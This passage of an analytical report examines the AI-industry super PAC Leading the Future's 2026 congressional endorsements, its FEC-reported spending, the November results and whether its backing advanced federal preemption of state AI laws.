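Hern hoped to take over Mullin's role as a go-between for the House and Senate. He knew the House well. While considering a run for speaker in 2023, he spoke with all 221 Republican members, according to Roll Call. A go-between could be useful to a group seeking preemption, because the House had passed the 2025 moratorium and the Senate had removed it. But he would be useful in the same way to any group that needed both chambers to agree on a bill.

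His record puts him at the fourth level of the scale. The statement he issued after voting for the final budget bill in July 2025 doesn't affect that placement, because the bill no longer included the moratorium.

### Letlow

Letlow sat on the Appropriations Committee, which writes the annual spending bills, and on the Education and Workforce Committee. She was vice chair of the Appropriations subcommittee that funds labor, health and education programs, according to Legisletter's *Representative Julia Letlow, Republican from Louisiana*. Congress.wiki's *Record* (2026) shows that she still held her education seat on April 15, 2026, when the House ranked Kevin Kiley of California directly after her on that committee.

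These posts gave her a say over federal money for schools, including any spent on AI tools or on training teachers to use them. Republicans could also try to attach preemption to a spending bill, as they had tried to do with the defense bill. However, conditions on education or health grants would be an indirect way to stop states from regulating AI developers.

Letlow appears to have used neither committee to promote legislation on AI in education. Her office's press releases from the fall of 2025 cover subjects such as farm aid and the government shutdown. In August 2026, after the endorsement, her office promoted Workforce Pell, a program of federal grants for short job-training courses. AI could make such courses more important, but Letlow argued for the program by citing a shortage of workers.

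Letlow's constituents had more reason than most to care about AI because Meta was building its Hyperion data center in Richland Parish, in her district. DeSmog's *In Louisiana, Data Center Hype Faces AI Regulation and Community Resistance* (2026) described a site the size of Manhattan that would need ten new gas-fired power plants. Its registered water use of 23 million gallons a day would nearly double the whole parish's withdrawals. DeSmog, which reports critically on the fossil fuel industry, also counted at least 24 bills to restrict AI in the Louisiana legislature's 2026 session.

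Route Fifty's *Louisiana scraps some, but not all, AI proposals after Trump threats* (2026) reported in April that pressure from Washington was leading lawmakers to abandon some of those bills, such as limits on chatbots' interactions with children and on the use of AI in health insurance decisions. Others could still move forward, including a ban on AI-generated material in paid political advertisements and rules for mental health chatbots.

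Nearly all of these proposals concerned how people and businesses use AI. The 2025 moratorium, which Letlow voted for as part of the budget bill, would have stopped Louisiana from enforcing most of them. A law limited to model development would probably not affect most of them. Which version of preemption she supported would therefore matter more to Louisiana than whether she supported it at all, and she does not seem to have said which. Like Hern, she belongs at the fourth level.

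Letlow's race was the least settled of the three. Cassidy, whom Trump wanted to defeat, came third in the Republican primary in mid-May, leaving Letlow to face Fleming, the state treasurer and a former congressman. Fox News called her the favorite for both the nomination and the general election. Fleming's view of state AI laws is unclear, so the group's support for Letlow does not show that it saw a difference between the two on AI.

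### AI record, likely victory or Trump's backing

Of the three, only Barr has a public record on AI that could explain much of the group's choice. That record does not fully explain it, because Cameron and Morris also supported preemption, but Barr was more enthusiastic about AI and had a House record the group could examine. The group had begun spending on him before the primary, so the May 22 endorsement confirmed a choice it had already made.

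Hern and Letlow offered much less on AI but had good chances of winning. Those chances are hard to separate from Trump's support, especially for Hern, whose potential rivals dropped out once Trump endorsed him. In Louisiana, Leading the Future could have waited five weeks for the runoff and endorsed the winner. By backing Letlow earlier, it took a small risk to earn more of her gratitude.

The group's support for a fourth Senate candidate, Kurt Alme of Montana, fits the same pattern. Alme, a former federal prosecutor, had Trump's endorsement and had never served in Congress, so he had no votes there on AI. When the group announced new spending in late May, it described its backing of Obernolte as support for "proven legislative champions". Moffatt described the wider effort as a way to "cultivate a deep bench of pro-innovation leaders in Congress". Hern and Letlow fit Moffatt's description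 much better than the one the group used for Obernolte.

Byron Donalds's campaign for governor of Florida is a harder case because the group backed him even though he apparently opposed federal preemption. In February 2026 it planned to spend $5 million on Donalds, a House Republican. Its advertisements promoted Trump's endorsement of him and avoided mentioning AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Rival AI PACs Spend Big in Florida to Sway Trump’s Governor Pick* (2026). Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported that Public First, the network's main opponent, later ran advertisements for Donalds because he seemed to oppose federal preemption. He had also signaled support for a state AI bill of rights.

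The case makes it risky to infer Hern's or Letlow's views on preemption from Leading the Future's support, though the group may not have known all this in February and a governor does not vote on federal law. Trump's backing was probably the more important consideration in both endorsements. Trump had signed the order against state AI laws and his White House had written the March framework, so helping his candidates could also keep the group on good terms with preemption's most powerful supporter.

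## Spending, election results and what an endorsement can change

Federal filings show that the Leading the Future network spent about $2.35 million on the May slate, all of it for the three Senate candidates. That is an eighth of the $18.8 million the network spent supporting Republicans. Scalise and Guthrie had received nothing from the network by early June, and none of the seven House members had received as much as $1 million by December.

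| Member | Network's reported spending | Seat before the election | Result on November 3, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letlow | About $1.2 million | In a "solidly red" state | Very probably won |
| Barr | $676,368 in the primary | Possibly safe, as of March | Won |
| Hern | $473,518 by early July | In a state Trump won by 34 points | Very probably won |
| Scalise | None by early June | Opponent had little money | Unverified |
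| Guthrie | None by early June | Solid Republican | Unverified |
| Hudson | Under $985,500, possibly nothing | Solid Republican | Unverified |
| Fedorchak, Hill, Baumgartner, Gooden | Under $985,500 each, possibly nothing | Rating unverified | Unverified |

These sums are spending that the network's committees reported to the FEC, not amounts the group promised to spend. A super PAC that spends $10,000 or more on a race has to report it within 48 hours, and sooner in the last weeks before an election. It doesn't have to file such a report for an endorsement or a promise of support. The $985,500 ceiling comes from Citation Needed, whose latest page on the network lists the eight candidates, out of 50, who attracted the most money. Letlow is fourth. The eighth, a New York Democrat, got $985,500, so the other nine members of the slate must each have received less.

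### Where the money went

American Mission, the network's Republican arm, had spent $467,138 on Letlow by mid-June, according to Transformer. Citation Needed's *Recent expenditures* lists two more purchases, on June 18 and June 25, totaling $200,000 just before her runoff. The group's spending on her later reached $1.2 million. It probably spent most of the remaining half a million dollars after she had secured the nomination, in a state that Fox News called solidly red in a report carried by WFMD, a Maryland radio station.

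Cryptocurrency super PACs gave Barr far more help, spending $7.8 million to support him in the primary by Citation Needed's count. American Mission therefore supplied only about 8 percent of the technology money that super PACs spent on him. Other groups also helped him, and Everett (2026) reported in *Republican spending rises in Kentucky Senate race* that one was spending $750,000 on an advertisement attacking Nate Morris. Barr also had Trump's endorsement. Given these other advantages, his victory is very weak evidence of the power of AI money.

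The network first spent money on Hern about two weeks after announcing its support. American Mission's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) lists $220,617 for advertising and text messages in the days before the June 16 primary. It also lists $330,085 for Barry Moore, who was in a runoff for an Alabama Senate seat. On July 2 the committee spent another $252,901 on Hern. Citation Needed lists that spending under the general election, while Transformer lists it under the primary, which Hern had already won.

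Leading the Future's main opponent, the Public First network, spent even more on Hern. Its Republican arm, Defending Our Values, spent $808,341 supporting him, 70 percent more than American Mission, according to Citation Needed's *Oklahoma*. Public First wants stronger AI safeguards and opposes the kind of preemption that Leading the Future wants. Each network may have hoped to win Hern over, or had private reasons to think he agreed with it. Both also had an obvious reason to support him, since he was almost certain to become a senator.

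Technology companies and their executives donated directly to the House members' campaigns, separately from any super PAC spending. By early June, AI and cryptocurrency donors, which Citation Needed counts together, had given $110,100 to Scalise, $104,533 to Guthrie and $37,000 to Hudson. Andreessen Horowitz or its executives gave $79,100 in support of Scalise and $35,000 in support of Guthrie. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave Guthrie the legal maximum, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. These donations could not have mattered much to their campaigns, since Scalise had raised $9.3 million to his Democratic opponent's $72,800, and Guthrie had raised $4.2 million.

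The super PAC network may have spent some money supporting the House members later. A July copy of Citation Needed's *Networks* put the network's spending in support of Republicans at $9.3 million, about half its final total. The network spent $5.2 million supporting Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina over the whole campaign. Even if all of that came after July, nearly $4 million of the later spending would have gone to supporting Republicans other than her and Letlow.

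The filings also reveal little about who produced the advertising. American Mission paid for Hern's ads through a company, Summit Ridge Media Group. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes Sledge's analysis of the filings, puts American Mission's spending through that company at $17.4 million since December 2025. Campaign Legal Center complained to the FEC in May that the practice hides the consultants and advertisers who do the work. Leading the Future has said its methods are legal. The FEC did not have enough commissioners in October to act on the complaint.

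### The results and the change of control

On election night, Barr won Mitch McConnell's Senate seat (O'Connell, 2026, *Andy Barr Rides Away With It, Wins KY Senate Seat*), but Zach Dembo, a Democrat, won the House seat Barr had given up to run (Touchberry, 2026, *Democrat Zach Dembo flips key Kentucky House seat*). Barr might have held the district as the incumbent, though many Republican incumbents lost that night. Leading the Future thus gained an ally in the Senate, while the House lost a Republican who had openly supported preemption.

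Letlow and Hern very probably won as well. Molly White, who runs Citation Needed, listed the technology industry's losses the next morning in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026). Her list includes a Kansas race in which AI groups had spent only $81,000, but not Letlow's race in Louisiana or Hern's in Oklahoma.

The seven House results are unverified. In the spring, Quiver Quantitative's *Fundraising in Kentucky's 2nd Congressional District* and its page on North Carolina's 9th described Guthrie's and Hudson's seats as solidly Republican. Those ratings, normally almost conclusive, are weaker evidence than usual because Democrats took Senate seats in Texas, Kansas and South Carolina in November.

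Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats won control of Congress. From January 3, 2027, the slate's House members will lose most of the powers that made them valuable, even if all seven were reelected. A Democrat will chair Energy and Commerce and decide whether it marks up an AI bill. Guthrie could stay on as its senior Republican, with the right to offer amendments and negotiate but no control over the agenda. Hill could do the same on Financial Services. Hudson will no longer chair his subcommittee. Fedorchak could lose her committee seat, because the new minority will get fewer seats and its most junior members are usually the first to lose theirs.

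Scalise will no longer be majority leader. House Republicans could still choose him for a senior post in the minority, but minority leaders don't schedule floor votes. Democrats will also control the Rules Committee, so they will decide whether Republicans may offer a preemption amendment to someone else's bill.

Hill will also have lost several of his partners. Four Republicans introduced his financial privacy bill, which would override state privacy laws. Barr is leaving for the Senate, and *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) lists the other two, Bryan Steil and Bill Huizenga, among the losers. But both House Democrats who introduced Hill's AI testing bill, Ritchie Torres and Josh Gottheimer, won. If that bill has a future in the House, it will depend more on them than on Hill. Leading the Future's network spent $1.1 million supporting Torres, which may prove more useful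 than its endorsement of Hill, the outgoing chairman.

### Backing sure winners

White accuses cryptocurrency and AI super PACs of a "back the winners" strategy, in which they spread fairly small sums across races their candidates are almost sure to win. This buys or rewards loyalty and raises the win rate a group can advertise afterward.

White's best evidence concerns Fairshake, the cryptocurrency group on which Leading the Future modeled itself. A Fairshake spokesman said the group had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92 percent. White sorted the races by how close forecasters expected them to be. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favorites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of the group's $154.5 million went to candidates who lost.

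In *Election results*, White calls a race competitive if forecasters rate it a toss-up or leaning toward one party. A win in any other race is weak evidence of a group's power, because the favorite would most likely have won anyway.

The May slate fits her description fairly well. All three Senate seats were in Republican states, at least two of the House seats were solidly Republican, and Hern had no serious rival for his nomination. A high success rate for these ten would therefore prove almost nothing. It would also have cost the group very little, since a group can count a winner it endorsed without spending money on the race.

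The criticism is less fair for Barr and Letlow. In a state that reliably elects Republicans, the primary often decides who wins the seat, and White herself counts Barr's primary as competitive. American Mission took some risk by spending in both primaries, although Trump had endorsed both candidates. Her criticism is fairer for the money that apparently went to Letlow after the runoff.

The network had followed the same pattern since the first primaries. In March it spent $747,550 on Chris Gober and $511,025 on Jessica Steinmann, two Texas candidates endorsed by Trump. Both won the majority that Texas requires to avoid a runoff. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* concluded that neither race had been close, and suggested that the money was meant to show how powerful the AI lobby had become.

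Sledge calculated in late October that competitive November races had received only 5 percent of the direct spending by the two main AI networks, Leading the Future and Public First. The two had put $50.7 million into primaries and $8.5 million into the general election. Leading the Future provided $7.4 million of the general-election money and was spending in only one competitive race, Graham's.

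The group spent more in the final days. According to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, WIRED put the group's general-election total at about $10 million, mostly in safe seats, with just over $20 million left in the bank. So the group had the money to enter more close races and chose not to. The campaign finance experts Sledge interviewed thought the group had seen how unpopular AI had become. About three-quarters of likely voters polled in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio said they would be less likely to support a candidate who had help from an AI super PAC. A rival super PAC commissioned the poll, and people often overstate how much such things affect their votes. Still, a candidate in a close race had some reason not to want the group's help.

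Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Public First called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Public First is not a neutral observer, and several Republicans it had supported also lost.

Leading the Future had described its record much more favorably in the spring. According to Fox News, the group claimed victories in North Carolina, Texas and Illinois, where it had helped candidates in both parties win primaries. The North Carolina candidate, Laurie Buckhout, had received $509,000. She won her primary but lost in November to Representative Don Davis, a Democrat, after another group, which favors AI regulation, spent $612,000 against her.

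### Whether the endorsements advance preemption

The endorsements can advance preemption only if the ten endorsed Republicans control what happens to a bill, the group's support affects how they use that control, and their actions change the law.

In May 2026 Guthrie and Scalise had a good deal of control, but it was mostly the power to stop bills. Preempting state AI laws requires Congress to pass a bill, and if it does nothing, those laws stay in force.

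Sledge suggested another purpose in The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026). The AI groups may simply want to "buy themselves a few friends in Congress", since members who can stop regulation may be as useful as members who can pass laws. This explains the spending well if the donors mainly fear new federal duties, but poorly if they want preemption, because a member who blocks a federal AI bill also blocks the most likely means of overriding state law. Leading the Future says it wants a national framework, which requires members who can make a deal.

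There is little sign that Leading the Future's support changed what any of the ten did. Guthrie put the moratorium into his committee's budget bill in May 2025, three months before the group existed. Baumgartner introduced his preemption bill eight months before the endorsement, and Scalise tried to pass preemption through the defense bill six months before it. These men already agreed with the group when it endorsed them. Afterward, Scalise repeated his earlier position, and Guthrie postponed the most promising preemption bill of the year.

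Endorsing existing allies can still change the law if it helps them beat opponents who disagree. The May slate offered few chances to do that, since none of the three Senate candidates had a strong Republican rival known to oppose preemption. A Democrat in Guthrie's or Hudson's seat would probably have voted differently on preemption, but neither seat looked close when the group made its endorsements.

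Even Guthrie, Scalise and Baumgartner, who had worked hardest for preemption, did not get it into law. These failures came before the endorsements, so they are not evidence that the endorsements failed. They do show that preemption needed agreement with Democrats and doubtful Republicans, and ten more promises from sympathetic Republicans could not provide that.

The Democratic victory makes the three Senate candidates more useful to the group than the seven House members. Republicans can no longer pass preemption in a budget bill with only their own votes. But Senate Democrats will still need some Republicans to reach 60 votes on an AI safety law, and those Republicans can ask for preemption in return. Barr could be among them until January 2033, as could Letlow and Hern if they won. It is uncertain whether they would insist on preemption, especially Letlow and Hern, who have said little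 about state AI laws. Any other Republican senators from those three states would have had the same bargaining power.

Defenders of the strategy could reply that its purpose was to keep existing allies, not to change minds. AI became much less popular during 2026, and some Republican governors had already attacked preemption. Without some sign that the industry would support him, a member who backed preemption in 2025 might have quietly dropped it a year later. If so, the benefit would be invisible, because members would simply keep the position they already held.

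This is plausible, and the ten cases alone cannot rule it out. A better test would compare the ten with Republicans who had similar records and districts but received no support, to see which group moved away from preemption faster. But Leading the Future chose its allies partly for their loyalty, so they might have moved more slowly even without its support. Scalise and Guthrie also had little need of help. Both had well-funded campaigns and had committed themselves publicly, and the president wanted the same thing they did.

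The case that spending buys access is stronger, and the money spent on Hern is the best evidence for it. Two networks that disagree about preemption both paid to help him, and he can listen to both even though he cannot satisfy both if he has to vote on it. A new senator with no detailed position on AI may well be influenced by whoever helps his staff understand a complicated bill, and a few exceptions or definitions in that bill can decide which state laws survive.

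The endorsements add less access to Guthrie and Scalise. Guthrie was hearing from technology executives before the super PAC existed, and Andreessen Horowitz and its executives could donate to both men directly. The endorsements seem intended more to thank the two men than to start a relationship with them.

Even a small chance of shaping a national AI law could be worth several million dollars to investors with billions at stake, so the donors could think the endorsements worth making even if they doubt that endorsements usually work.

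Publicly supporting allies can also warn other politicians that the same money might be used against them. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against Bores, who lost to Micah Lasher. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the money did not put an opponent of regulation in the seat. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that the group did not celebrate, and quotes a critic who took this to mean that the group knew it had not caused the defeat.

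Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill. He attacked AI super PACs during his campaign for the state Senate and won his race in June. His win does not prove that other politicians were unafraid, since those who stay silent out of fear seldom say so. But that fear depends on believing that the money can end a career, which became harder to believe in November, when Sherrod Brown won a Senate race in Ohio after the cryptocurrency industry had spent $64 million to stop him. White argues that lawmakers now have much less reason to fear Fairshake, whose method Leading the Future had copied.

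Leading the Future was even less of a threat to House Republicans, because its network spent nothing against anyone in their party. Public First wants stronger regulation, and its network spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican who lost his seat. It was a very good year for Democrats, so the AI money may have made no difference. But a House Republican worried about AI money had more reason to fear Public First than Leading the Future.
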